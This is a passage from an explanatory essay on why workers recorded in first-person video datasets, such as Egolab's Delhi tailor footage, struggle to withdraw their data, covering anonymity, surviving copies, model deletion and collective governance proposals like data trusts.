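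People can withdraw from a dataset only if they know they are in it. The makers of FFHQ let people ask for their pictures to be removed, but Andrews and colleagues call this option hollow because people who never agreed to take part may not know their faces are included. Many datasets are open only to approved researchers, so the people in them can't check. First-person video is even harder to search because it may show only the worker's hands.

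Anonymity can also prevent people from withdrawing their recordings from a dataset if they change their minds. While Egolab had a list matching cameras to workers, it could in principle have found one tailor's recordings and deleted them. Destroying the list would make the tailor harder to identify, but it would also leave the company with no easy way to find the recordings.

Copies are the next obstacle. In December 2025 Build AI, the American company that later bought Egolab, put 100,000 hours of first-person video on the public platform Hugging Face, as Scroll reports. The video predates the trials in the Delhi factories, so it can't include them. But anyone who does appear in it would have to reach every person who downloaded a copy. Suppose that 20 organisations have one, and that each has a 90% chance of deleting a clip on request:

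chance that all 20 delete it = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Even with such cooperative users, a copy of the clip will probably survive somewhere. Developers kept using the 2011 release of ImageNet, for example, after its makers had withdrawn it.

Deleting every copy of a dataset would still leave the models trained on it. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models, so this is legally possible, at least in the United States. In practice, as Whitney and Norman explain, a company needs detailed records of which data went into which model, and the regulator needs a way to verify the deletion. Generated faces and other derived data add to what the company has to track.

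Some of these problems are easier to prevent than to repair. Andrews and colleagues recommend systems that let people approve or refuse each new use of their data, with an alternative for those who are not online. They also suggest a board or charitable trust in which participants' representatives decide how others may use the dataset. A board of tailors could refuse a buyer on behalf of everyone recorded, which is closer to Kapoor's collective rights than separate consent forms are. But the board could refuse buyers only while it controlled the recordings, so it would have to exist before any copy left the factory.
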